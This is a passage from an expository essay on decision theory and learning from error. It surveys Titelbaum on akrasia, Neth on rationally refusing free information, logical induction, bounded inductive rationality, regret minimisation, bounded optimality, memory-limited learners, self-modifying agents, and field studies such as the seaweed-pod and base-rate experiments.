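An agent can also have misleading evidence about the rules of good reasoning. Suppose a respected teacher tells the agent that one should expect a fair coin to land tails after five heads in a row. It might seem rational to believe the teacher.

Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality. Most false beliefs can be rational if one's evidence is misleading, but on his view false beliefs about these requirements can't. The thesis covers only requirements that one can know without observing the world. For example, if you misread a sentence on a napkin and so believe that it states a requirement of rationality, you may be wrong without being irrational.

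Titelbaum's premise is that akrasia is irrational. In the case of beliefs, akrasia means having a belief or credence while also believing that rationality forbids it. We can see roughly how the thesis follows by applying this premise to the coin:

1. Suppose that rationality requires a credence of one half in tails, but also permits the agent to believe that this credence is forbidden.
2. If the agent has both the credence and the belief, it is akratic.
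3. If it gives up the credence, it breaks the requirement.
4. So it can't hold the belief and be fully rational, and rationality does not permit the belief after all.

Titelbaum also argues that we can't treat logic as just another subject on which people may reasonably be unsure. Suppose an agent's credence is only 0.95 that if all humans are mortal, then the human Socrates is mortal. It could then have a credence of 0.90 that all humans are mortal but only 0.85 that Socrates is. If we excuse its doubt about logic, we also have to excuse it for being more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is.

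Surprisingly, the thesis implies that one's total evidence can never be misleading about what rationality requires. It also implies that if two equally informed and equally rational people disagree, whoever judged the evidence correctly at first should not change their view. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, notes that many philosophers believe such a disagreement can require people to revise their beliefs even if they judged the evidence correctly. The pilot case suggests why. If an equally able co-pilot gets 411 litres for the same flight, each of them has some reason to suspect their own sum, and the one who is right doesn't feel any different from the one who is wrong.

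One can also reject Titelbaum's premise. Christensen, in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, says there are good reasons to doubt principles that forbid akratic beliefs. The unmarked clock provides a possible counterexample. The hand is at 53 and the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, so its credence that the number is even should be 2/3. But if the hand were at 52, the evidence would be "51, 52 or 53", and if it were at 54, the evidence would be "53, 54 or 55", so in both cases the right credence would be 1/3. The agent should therefore be 2/3 confident that the number is even, and also 2/3 confident that its credence in this should be 1/3.

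A defender of Titelbaum can reply that this agent is unsure what its evidence is, not what rationality requires given that evidence. This would save the restricted thesis, but the premise would also have to be narrower than "akrasia is always irrational", and the narrower premise is less obviously true.

### Refusing free information

An agent's doubts about its own reasoning also affect whether it should look at new evidence. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalise on what it learns, and an agent with these doubts does not meet this assumption. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that without this certainty, maximising expected utility can require an agent to refuse free information, even if the agent always does conditionalise.

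Neth argues that rational agents should not be certain that they will update correctly. Whether an agent will do so is a question about the world, and a stroke could prevent it. An agent that gave such a failure zero credence would still give it zero credence after learning that it had taken a drug that distorts reasoning. Neth adds that any physical agent, including an AI system, can malfunction.

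In Neth's first example, someone will toss a fair coin twice. Ann can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. She values only money. Each bet loses $0.50 on average, so if she decides now, she declines. She can also see the first toss for free before deciding. If she conditionalises on what she sees, she will still decline. But she thinks that, with probability ε, she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90 percent confident that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then make a bet that she currently regards as bad. Looking therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so she should refuse to look.

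The first toss was useless to Ann in any case, so Neth gives another example in which it is informative. The coin now has an unknown bias, and after one head, the right credence in another is 2/3. Ann can bet a dollar at even odds, or make a rash bet that wins $2 or loses $10:

- If she sees the first toss and updates correctly, she makes the even bet on the same result. This is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a dollar.
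- If she becomes overconfident, she makes the rash bet. By her current standards, this is worth 2 × 2/3 − 10 × 1/3 = −2 dollars.
- If she doesn't look, she can expect nothing better than 0.

Looking is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. She should refuse to look if her credence that she will become overconfident is above 1/7. (In Neth's version she becomes 90 percent confident, at which point the two bets look equally good to her, so she has to be slightly more confident than that for the example to work.)

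Neth proves that any positive credence in failing to conditionalise makes free information harmful in at least one possible choice. Suppose the correct credence would be 0.6 but Ann might end up at 0.8. We can then offer her a bet worth taking only if her credence is above 0.7. The proof assumes that her failures are unrelated to which act is actually best. Under the same assumption, doubts about her updating can never make information more valuable to her, but it may still be worth having, as in the biased coin example when ε is below 1/7.

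Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, describes a teacher who prefers not to know students' names while grading, for fear of giving too much weight to their earlier marks. He points out that agents with such doubts may be perfect Bayesians. So an agent can meet the definition of an ideal agent and still be right to refuse free evidence. This weakens the argument that an ideal agent has nothing to learn from mistakes. That argument uses Good's theorem to show that the agent has collected every reason it could get for free, but an agent that doubts its own future reasoning may not have done so.

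## How agents with limited computation learn from their errors

A bounded agent, which has limited computation, memory or attention, can have all the relevant facts and still get the answer wrong because it hasn't worked out everything that follows from them. Its error can then reveal something that its information already implied. An ideal agent can't learn this way because it has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, though it may doubt how well it will reason in the future.

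### A bet on a prime number

Suppose someone offers an agent a ticket that costs 30 cents and pays a dollar if 8,633 is prime. The agent knows what a prime is and how to divide. It sees at a glance that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, and about 41 percent of numbers this size that pass that check are prime. It expects to gain 11 cents, so it buys the ticket. But 8,633 is 89 × 97, so the agent loses 30 cents.

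An ideal agent would have refused, because it is logically omniscient and therefore certain that 8,633 is not prime. The laws of probability require this certainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, and in standard logic every statement implies every mathematical truth. A coherent agent must therefore be at least as sure that 8,633 is not prime as that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues make the same point about the 87,653rd digit of π in *Logical Induction* (2016).

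The bounded agent's credence of 0.41 is therefore incoherent, and anyone who has done the division can win money from it without risk. When the agent learns of the factors 89 and 97, it learns something that already followed from its information. It could have found them by trying the 24 primes up to 89.

A premise of the argument against learning from mistakes is that an agent can learn only from a mistake it had reason to avoid. This purchase was such a mistake, because the agent's information contained a decisive reason not to buy, which the agent found only afterward. The argument fails for agents with limited computation because they don't use all their information correctly.

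Conditionalisation can't describe this kind of learning because it starts from coherent credences. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the philosopher Ellery Eells noted that the usual ban on losing bets is too strict for real reasoners. A bookmaker can beat them by knowing just one logical fact that they don't.

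### Prices that no trader can beat forever

Logical induction replaces that ban with a weaker one. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's credences as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true. A credence of 0.41 is therefore a price of 41 cents. Each day the agent posts its prices and must buy or sell at them, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven statements.

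The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A logical inductor can't price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. Suppose it did, and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 20, the trader would have risked at most $10 and would gain 50 cents a day from then on.

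A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose a share in one statement costs 20 cents, a share in another costs 30 cents, and the prover has shown that at least one of the statements is true. Ten shares in each cost $5 together and are worth at least $10.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build a logical inductor:

1. List all the efficient traders and let one more join the market each day.
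2. Give each trader limited budgets, so that its losses can't grow without limit.
3. Combine all their orders into one, giving less weight to traders further down the list.
4. Find prices at which this combined order can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. These are the agent's credences for the day.

For the last step to work, the traders' orders must change gradually with the price. For example, the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" is true at 49 cents, so traders want to buy, and false at 50, so they want to sell. No price would balance their orders if they switched abruptly, but if they switch gradually, they neither buy nor sell at some price near 50 cents.

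A logical inductor's errors about some statements can improve its credences about others. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. We can prove it for a particular input only by running the program, which takes longer and longer as the inputs grow. If the agent kept charging less than 95 cents for bets that pay $1 if the output is 0, 1 or 2, a trader could buy them, wait for the proofs and gain more than 5 cents each time. So for large enough n, the agent must be nearly certain by day n that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, perhaps years before the proof arrives.

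Some earlier results about ideal agents also hold approximately for agents with limited computation. An ideal agent's expected future credence equals its present one, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar equality for logical inductors that becomes exact in the long run. An agent could satisfy this equality and still expect its future self to be certain of a statement exactly when the statement is false. A further theorem roughly rules this out. Given that its later credence in a statement will be above 80 percent, a logical inductor's present credence in that statement should be at least about 80 percent.

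Calibration is harder, because the answers can arrive long after the forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group is entirely true or entirely false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to calculate, so the right credence for every statement is 50 percent. But if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90 percent of the first 1,111 statements are true, and if the next 10,000 are false, at least 90 percent of the first 11,111 are false. The agent's record can swing like this forever, even though it has no better forecast to make. The theorem on calibration therefore guarantees a good record only if the frequency of true statements converges.

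These guarantees don't apply to any particular day. An agent can price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for a million years and still be a logical inductor, provided it eventually stops. No algorithm can calculate, for every theorem, when its price will rise above any given level for good. If one could, we could use it to test whether any statement has a proof, which no algorithm can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a level below one dollar that the price is still under after the day calculated for that level. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below one dollar.

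Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the method for practical use. It also provides no way to choose what to think about, so it wouldn't help an agent that has a minute to decide a question about 8,633.

### Testing promises of reward

A logical inductor assigns credences but doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends a similar idea to decisions. In one of its examples, one option pays 1 or 0 depending on a binary digit of π that is too remote to calculate feasibly, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. The only guidance from Bayesian decision theory is to calculate the digit. If the agent can't predict the digit better than chance, the sensible choice is the certain 0.6.

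Their agent faces a long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. A hypothesis in this theory also recommends an option and gives an estimate, which they call its promise. The agent meets their criterion if two conditions hold:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
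- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The total by which the rewards in those tests fell short of the promises must grow without limit.

So the agent can keep turning down a better promise only if it has growing evidence that such promises fail.

Suppose each decision is between a new remote digit and a sure payment x, which varies. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches this promise, so from some point on the agent's estimate must be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same applies to 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5. Since the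 agent may not overestimate, it has to earn what it estimates, which it can do only by choosing the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above 0.5, with exceptions that become negligible.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid their promises, but never more than their wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose that one option always pays 0.5 and another always pays 0.6. A hypothesis with a wealth of 2 recommends the first option and promises 0.9:

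- It wins three auctions, loses 0.4 each time and has 0.8 left.
- It then bids 0.8, wins again and has 0.5 left.
- A rival that recommends the second option and promises 0.6 now outbids it, and breaks even every time it wins.

Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so it can be tested again. For the first hypothesis on the list, the allowance could be 1/n in round n. The one that promised 0.9 needs to accumulate a little over 0.1 before it can outbid its rival. This takes about 105 rounds after round 1,000 but about 105,000 rounds after round 1,000,000. The tests never stop, but they become so rare that they barely reduce the average reward per round.

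The ideal agent choosing between the safe and risky options abandoned a good option forever one time in four. An agent that meets this criterion, and whose hypotheses include a suitable one about the risky option, would keep returning to it. If that option gave an average reward of 0.8, the agent would eventually average at least 0.8 a round. But it would give up reward on tests that the ideal agent had calculated were not worth making. The criterion also counts only the reward from the current decision, so it doesn't protect the agent from a test that leads into a trap.

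Oesterheld and colleagues prove general versions of these results. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain payment, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that payment. The same holds for the average payment of an option whose payments are random, or follow a fixed rule but look random to any agent with limited computation.

The result for games is weaker. Suppose two such agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent can guarantee itself 0.3 by always betraying. The agents can settle into almost any pattern that gives each more than 0.3 on average, including nearly constant cooperation. For example, if they betray only in the same rounds, every test of betrayal yields 0.3, and the agents have good reason to reject promises of more than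 0.7. But nearly constant betrayal also meets the criterion, so the theorem doesn't predict which pattern they will learn.

These results also hold only in the long run, and the agent may choose badly at first. The agent needs slightly more computation than the hypotheses it tests. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the hypotheses include everything computable within some time limit, the agent can't be computable within that limit, except in trivial cases.

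### Following experts in proportion to their record

Regret minimisation provides a guarantee for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, several experts, which could be people, programs or simple rules, give the agent advice, and following any expert's advice leads to a loss between 0 and 1. The agent's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert.

A standard method is multiplicative weights. The agent starts by giving every expert a weight of 1. In each round it follows an expert drawn at random in proportion to the weights, then sees the loss each expert's advice would have caused. It multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets how strongly the agent reacts to errors.

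Suppose there are 10 experts and η is 0.043. In the first round, six experts are right and have a loss of 0, and four are wrong and have a loss of 1. The weights of the four fall from 1 to 0.958. The agent's probability of following each of them in the next round falls from 10 to 9.74 percent, and its probability of following each of the others rises to 10.17 percent. One error changes these probabilities only slightly, but an expert with 100 more errors than another has only about one seventieth of the other's weight.

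We can limit the regret after T rounds with N experts as follows:

1. The total weight starts at N. In each round its logarithm falls by at least η times the agent's expected cost, minus at most η²/8. (This correction comes from a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma.)
2. The total weight can never be less than the best expert's weight, which is e^(−η × that expert's total cost).
3. Combining these, the agent's expected total cost exceeds the best expert's by at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
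4. The best value of η is √(8 ln N / T), which makes the limit √(T ln N / 2).

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the agent can expect to make at most about 107 more errors than the best expert, or about 2,107 if the best expert makes 2,000. With 1,000 experts, the limit on extra errors rises only to about 186, but the agent must then update 1,000 weights.

The second step resembles the argument that limited an ideal agent's log loss. The update is also closely related to conditionalisation, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, and so is equivalent to using log loss with η set to 1. But multiplicative weights doesn't require any expert to be right, and the bound holds for any sequence of losses that doesn't depend on the agent's random draws.

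Over 100 rounds, the limit is about 10.7 extra errors. Over 10,000 rounds, it falls to about one extra error per 100 rounds. The agent is therefore guaranteed to do almost as well as the best expert only in the long run, and if all the experts perform poorly, it may too.

Low regret is also not always a sensible aim. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between an option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and one that gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option in that round, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always picks the first option gets 0.5 a round, the most it can get. But the agent's regret is also 0.5 a round, because the second option would have given 1 each time.

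If the agent's program doesn't randomise, the lowest regret it can achieve is 0.25 a round, by alternating between the options. It then earns only 0.25 a round, whereas an agent that meets the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues learns to take 0.5 every time. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that randomising can keep regret low in such cases, but find it implausible that rationality should require randomising.

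### Choosing a program in advance

These agents all improve as results come in, but a designer can instead build in the right response to limited computation from the start. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded optimal if no other program that its hardware can run would do better in its environment. They optimise the program rather than each separate act.

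Suppose an agent regularly receives offers like the one about 8,633, each for a number of about that size that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide. The agent can try further primes before it decides, but each division takes time worth 2 cents. Finding a factor saves the 30 cents that the ticket would have cost:

| Next division | Chance of finding a factor | Average saving | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
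| By 7 | 1 in 7 | 4.3 cents | 2.3 cents |
| By 11 | 1 in 11 | 2.7 cents | 0.7 cents |
| By 13 | 1 in 13 | 2.3 cents | 0.3 cents |
| By 17 | about 1 in 17 | 1.8 cents | −0.2 cents |

If the agent has to try primes in order, the best program divides by 7, 11 and 13 and buys the ticket if it finds no factor. With this program, the agent buys the ticket on 8,633, which is 89 × 97, and loses. That loss is no reason to change the program, because the calculation already allowed for such cases. The agent should reconsider only if it loses more often than expected, for example because the seller has been choosing such numbers on purpose.

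Russell and Subramanian contrast bounded optimality with other standards. Perfect rationality requires the best act at every instant, which is impossible if calculation takes time. Under calculative rationality, the agent eventually gives the answer that was right when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose its move. For 8,633, calculative rationality would require 21 further divisions, costing 42 cents in total, which is more than the price of the ticket.

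Metalevel rationality requires an agent to choose the best sequence of calculations for each decision. Here the best sequence is a single division by 89, but the agent would need to know the answer already to choose it. Russell and Subramanian point out more generally that choosing the best calculation is often harder than solving the original problem. A bounded optimal program avoids this difficulty because the designer chooses one program for all the numbers.

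Oesterheld and colleagues object that finding that program is generally hard, and that leaving this to the designer moves the problem from the agent to someone who also has limited computation. Their own agents are easier to construct but are guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the long run.

### Comparing two models at a time

*The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 1992) considers an agent that would like to average the forecasts of many models, as an ideal agent would, but can only work with two at once. It forecasts with its current model and picks another at random for comparison. After each observation, whether or not its forecast was wrong, it calculates which of the two models is more probable given all the data so far, and keeps that one.

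In the earlier example of weather that comes in spells, the agent at first thought spells a million times less probable than independent days. An ideal agent shifts its credence towards spells a little each day. If Laskey's agent starts with the model of independent days, it keeps forecasting 50 percent until its search reaches the spells model. If this happens on day 50 of typical weather, the data favour spells by about 15,000 to 1, which doesn't outweigh the low prior, so the agent rejects the model. If it happens after about day 72, the agent adopts the model at once and its forecasts jump.

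Laskey compares such jumps to the paradigm shifts that the historian Thomas Kuhn described in science. Failures of the current theory accumulate with little effect because the agent has no better theory, until one new model explains them. Laskey doesn't claim that people think this way.

If one of the models is correct and the search keeps returning to every model, the agent's forecasts converge to the correct ones. Without those returns, an agent that looked at spells only on day 50 would have rejected them forever. But Laskey notes that real forecasters don't have unlimited time. To do well sooner, they need diagnostic methods that use the current model's failures to suggest what to try next. For example, a forecaster who noticed errors of opposite sign after wet and dry days could look first at models in which one day's weather depends on the last.

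The method also requires the agent to remember all its past data so it can test each new model on them. Laskey considers a variant in which the agent compares two models only on data that arrive after it picks the second one. Such an agent may drop the correct model for one that happens to fit recent events.

### Errors that limited memory makes permanent

An agent with very little memory may keep making errors no matter how long it observes. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a coin lands heads 70 or 30 percent of the time. It can't store a count or a credence, only its position on a short scale. It moves up one step after heads and down one step after tails, unless it is already at that end of the scale. It guesses "70 percent" whenever it is in the upper half.

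If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, then in the long run the agent spends 7/3 times as much time in each position as in the one below it. It guesses wrongly 30 percent of the time with two positions, 15.5 percent with four, and about 1.4 percent with ten. An ideal agent would become practically certain of the truth, but this agent forgets what it has learned whenever it sees a long enough run of tails.

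In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2024) studies the best rules such agents could use. A world is small if it has few possible states relative to the agent's number of memory states, and big if it has many. Extra memory always reduces the loss from wrong guesses. As the world gets smaller, this loss shrinks towards zero at least exponentially, and the agent's guesses become almost the same as a Bayesian's.

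In big worlds the best rule may be to ignore some possibilities. In Leung's example, someone's team keeps doing badly, and either this person or a team-mate could lack ability. Tracking both possibilities takes memory, so someone who is fairly confident in their own ability may do best to use all their memory on judging the team-mate. If the team-mate does the same, they can see the same bad results forever and each blame the other. Leung also shows that even people with the same prior can disagree permanently if they have different amounts of memory.

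To make the best use of a limited memory, an agent sometimes has to leave out a hypothesis that may be true. This omission looks just like model error, but adding the hypothesis could make the agent's guesses worse overall.

### Learners that chase each other

Learning is also difficult when an agent is learning about something that learns too. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time.

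Suppose both players use multiplicative weights. After each round, each player multiplies the weight of each side of the coin by e raised to that side's chance of winning. The first player starts with a 60 percent chance of showing heads, and the second starts with a 50 percent chance. The second player begins to show tails more often, then the first does too, and the second then shifts towards heads. The first player's chance of showing heads falls to about 30 percent after seven rounds and rises to about 85 percent after fifteen. The swings keep getting wider, and smaller weight updates slow this down but don't reverse it.

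Each player keeps correcting a real error, but the other player has changed by the time the correction is made. The regret bound still holds for both players if η is suitably small, because it limits only how much better a player could have done with one fixed choice. It doesn't guarantee that they will ever settle on the equilibrium.

Limited computation can also help players. If players with unlimited computation repeat the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to betray every time. Russell and Subramanian report a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players can sustain nearly full cooperation if each has a memory that is not too large relative to the number of rounds.

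### Agents that modify themselves

An agent that makes mistakes might also be able to change its own program. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) report in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that earlier work had shown this ability to be harmless for perfectly rational agents, which would not give up their goals. But they find that it can be disastrous for an agent whose choices are only nearly optimal.

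Suppose the agent can earn up to 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so a perfect future is worth 10. Its choices are never more than 0.01 worse than the best available. A modification has no effect for 66 steps, then makes the agent earn nothing ever again. The loss is worth 10 at that point, but discounted to the present it is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01. This is within the agent's margin of error, so it might accept the modification.

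If the margin of error is ε and the discount factor is γ, the worst possible loss at step t is ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially with t until it reaches the value of the whole future. A more impatient agent is in greater danger because it gives less weight to distant harm.

An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs does not deteriorate in this way. If its predictions can be off by 1 percent at each step, with the same discount factor, its worst possible loss is about 1.65 and does not grow over time. The agent never accepts a modification it believes is harmful, and its beliefs are nearly correct.

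Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases. They assume that the agent can modify itself without restriction and that nobody else can correct it, and they don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. Still, the example shows how a bounded agent could lose its ability to learn from a mistake. If the modification replaces its goals, the agent will judge the results by its new goals and may not recognize the change as a mistake.

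## What learning from error involves beyond updating beliefs

After an error, an ideal agent only has to update its credences, because it has already taken in every detail of what it observed and worked out what each of its hypotheses implies about the cause. People often haven't done this work. They may not have looked at the relevant data, may blame the wrong part of their plan, or may never have thought of the true explanation. Sometimes a mistake is useful mainly because it prompts them to start this work.

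### The size of a seaweed pod

Farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia grow seaweed by tying cuttings, called pods, to lines in the shallow sea. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) reports a survey of 489 of these farmers, who had grown seaweed for 18 years on average. Nearly all could say how far apart their lines were, but 86 percent could not say how large their pods were, and 87 percent would not even guess the best size.

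The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. They asked 65 of them to cut pods as usual, sorted the pods into small, medium and large, and measured how each group grew. They estimated that the typical farmer would earn 7 percent more by always using the best of these sizes than by using the average one, and 23 percent more than by using the worst. For the other 52 farmers they tried a wider range of weights, and the estimated gain was 38 percent. These estimates are rough because the researchers assumed that prices and other methods would stay the same. The farmers did much better with the distance between pods, which they did pay attention to. Most already used 15 cm, which on 80 percent of the plots was the better of the two distances tested.

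The agent that abandoned a good option after one failure had too little data. The farmers had cut pods of many sizes every season, so in effect they had run an experiment for years without looking at the results. (They may also have experimented too little, since some of the best sizes were outside their usual range.)

Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model of a farmer who chooses rationally what to notice. Suppose keeping track of pod size takes effort worth 1 a season, and the best size would add 20 a season to earnings if size matters, which the farmer believes with credence 2 percent. Keeping track this season would let the farmer choose the best size next season, which is worth 0.02 × (20 − 1) = 0.38 on average. If the farmer looks only one season ahead, that is less than the effort is worth, so the farmer ignores pod size and never finds out whether it matters. If it does, the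 farmer loses 19 a season. Hanna and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit, however little effort attention takes, because a farmer with a low enough credence will ignore even a huge possible gain.

The farmers in the trials helped with the planting and weighing and could see all the raw figures, but their pod sizes in the next cycle did not differ detectably from those of a control group. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of the yields from his own plot, sorted by pod size, which contained no data he had not already seen. About two months later, this had raised the share of farmers who said they had changed a technique by 16 percentage points. The share in the control group was 11 percent. The farmers' pods were also about 7 grams heavier relative to the control group's, on a starting average of 106 grams. The evidence for the effect on pod size is fairly weak, because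 it is significant only at the 10 percent level, and in one version of the analysis not even at that level. The difference between the effects before and after the farmers saw the table is clearer.

### Why inattention protects an error

*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) explains why people may never notice even a harmful error. They ignore data that seem irrelevant according to their model of the world, and those are the data most likely to contradict it.

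Their main example is a woman who takes a medicine for colds. Suppose that a quick recovery is worth 10 to her and the medicine costs 2. She would recover quickly from 60 percent of her colds with or without it, but she is certain that the figure without it is only 30 percent. To decide whether the medicine is worth buying, she tracks her recoveries when she takes it and correctly learns that 60 percent are quick. She concludes that the medicine adds 30 percentage points, which are worth 3, so she goes on paying 2 for no benefit. To discover the error, she would have to track recoveries without the medicine, but she thinks she already knows how many of those are quick.

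She would have been better off starting out unsure of the second figure, because she would then have tracked both kinds of cold and found the truth.

An error is less likely to last if it affects something the person already watches. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues compare the cold medicine with a miracle cure for baldness. A man who believes in the baldness cure will eventually notice that he is still buying it instead of the shampoo he would need if it worked. Someone who believes in the cold medicine has no similar reason to doubt it, because colds end anyway. Similarly, a bagel seller who overestimates sales at the current price will notice the error when checking profits, but one who is wrong about sales at a price he has never charged may not notice, even if that error costs him more.

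An agent that only conditionalises could stay wrong even with full attention. The woman gives zero credence to the true figure of 60 percent without the medicine, so conditionalisation would keep her credence at zero even if she recorded every cold. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that people also drop a model when the data they have noticed become overwhelmingly more probable under a rival, even one they had ruled out. In their theory, attention corrects errors only because of this extra rule.

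### Two hundred rounds of feedback

The farmers and the woman with the cold did not look at the data that would have corrected them. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested what happens when people see such data repeatedly. They studied a familiar error called base-rate neglect. Suppose 15 percent of people have a disease, and a test is right 80 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 150 are sick, and 120 of them test positive. So do 170 of the 850 healthy people. Only 120 of the 290 people who test positive, or 41 percent, are therefore sick. Many people put this share at 80 percent because they ignore how rare the disease is.

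Subjects in the experiment faced a neutrally worded version of this problem for 200 rounds. In each round they stated how probable they thought each state was given the signal, and then saw the true state. The screen also showed a record of all earlier rounds. In a typical run, about 58 signals would be positive, and the state corresponding to being sick would occur in about 24 of those rounds. If the probability of that state after a positive signal were 80 percent, the chance of it occurring 24 or fewer times would be less than one in a billion.

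More than half of the subjects began with an answer that completely ignored the base rate. The average belief after a positive signal was 64 percent in the first round. By round 200 it had fallen only to 54 percent. Other groups did better:

| What subjects received | Average belief after a positive signal, round 200 |
|---|---|
| The 15 and 80 percent figures | 54% |
| The figures, and a message after round one if their answer was wrong | 43% |
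| The figures, and a running table of frequencies | 44% |
| No figures | 46% |
| No figures, and a running table of frequencies | 41% |

These averages include people who did not start at 80 percent, so they don't show exactly how much the people who started there improved. But the difference between the groups with and without the figures disappears when Esponda and colleagues leave out the subjects who began with complete base-rate neglect, so those subjects seem to be the ones who learned too little.

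An ideal agent that knew the two figures would answer 41 percent in the first round and learn nothing from the outcomes. The subjects who received the figures had enough information to do the same, so their mistake was in how they processed it. Giving them the figures made their final answers worse on average, because many of them used the figures to reach a wrong answer and trusted it.

Part of the problem was that subjects stopped looking at the feedback. In another version of the experiment, they could lock in their answers at any time and see no more feedback. Only half of those with the figures saw more than 20 rounds, and 4 percent saw all 200. Without the figures, 94 percent saw more than 20 rounds and 31 percent saw all 200. Esponda and colleagues estimate that this lack of attention and the subjects' excessive confidence in their first answers mattered about equally.

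The message after round one did not include the right answer or what subjects had done wrong. It still lowered the final average by 11 points, about as much as the 200 rounds had lowered it without the message. A plain statement that one's answer is wrong is harder to dismiss as chance than an unexpected outcome is.

### Which step was at fault

Learners who notice an error may still not know what caused it. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem, since it involves dividing the credit or blame for a result among the things that led to it.

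Suppose a baker mixes dough, lets it rise, and bakes it. The oven is too cool, so the baking is faulty, but the baker sees only a dense loaf. Beforehand, the baker's credence in a fault was 5 percent for mixing, 10 percent for rising and 20 percent for baking, each independent of the others. Any fault spoils the loaf, and nothing else does. The probability of a good loaf was therefore 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68.4 percent, and that of a bad one was 31.6 percent.

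The bad loaf makes the baker more suspicious of all three steps, including the two that are sound. Since a fault in any one step guarantees a bad loaf, the baker divides each credence by 0.316. Baking the same loaf again would teach the baker nothing, because the same fault would spoil it. A better test is to change one step and keep the others, for example by using a neighbour's oven that is known to work:

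| Faulty step | Before any loaf | After the bad loaf | If the neighbour's oven gives a good loaf | If it gives another bad loaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 5% | 16% | 0% | 34% |
| Rising | 10% | 32% | 0% | 69% |
| Baking | 20% | 63% | 100% | 20% |

The columns can total more than 100 percent because more than one step can be faulty. In the last column, the probability that the baker's own oven is faulty drops back to its original level, because a fault in mixing or rising is now certain and would have spoiled the first loaf by itself.

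The oven really is the problem, so the neighbour's oven gives a good loaf and the baker has found the fault. Changing the oven is also a sensible first test, because it has a 54 percent chance of producing a good loaf, compared with 11 percent for replacing only the mixing step.

An ideal agent makes these calculations instantly, so for such an agent credit assignment is just conditionalisation. For a person they soon become unmanageable, because three steps allow 7 combinations of faults but 20 allow more than a million. People also tend to leave some steps out of the calculation. After the first bad loaf, a baker who is certain that the oven is fine will have a credence of 34 percent that mixing was at fault and 69 percent that rising was, and may spend weeks improving steps that were never wrong.

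Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022) study learners who mistake their own elation or disappointment for part of the quality of what they are judging. Suppose a restaurant's meals are equally likely to be worth 6 or 10, and a diner expects 8. A meal worth 10 brings elation worth 1, but a meal worth 6 brings disappointment worth 2, because people usually feel losses more strongly than gains. If the diner attributes these feelings to the food, the meals seem to be worth 11 and 4, or 7.5 on average. If the meals were worth 4 or 12, the surprises would be twice as large and the average would seem to be 7. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong find that such learners undervalue things in proportion to how variable they are, and tend to give up on some that are worthwhile. Gagnon-Bartsch also reports a joint experiment with Bushong in which people's impressions of a task depended on how elated or disappointed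 they felt when they first worked on it.

### Where new hypotheses come from

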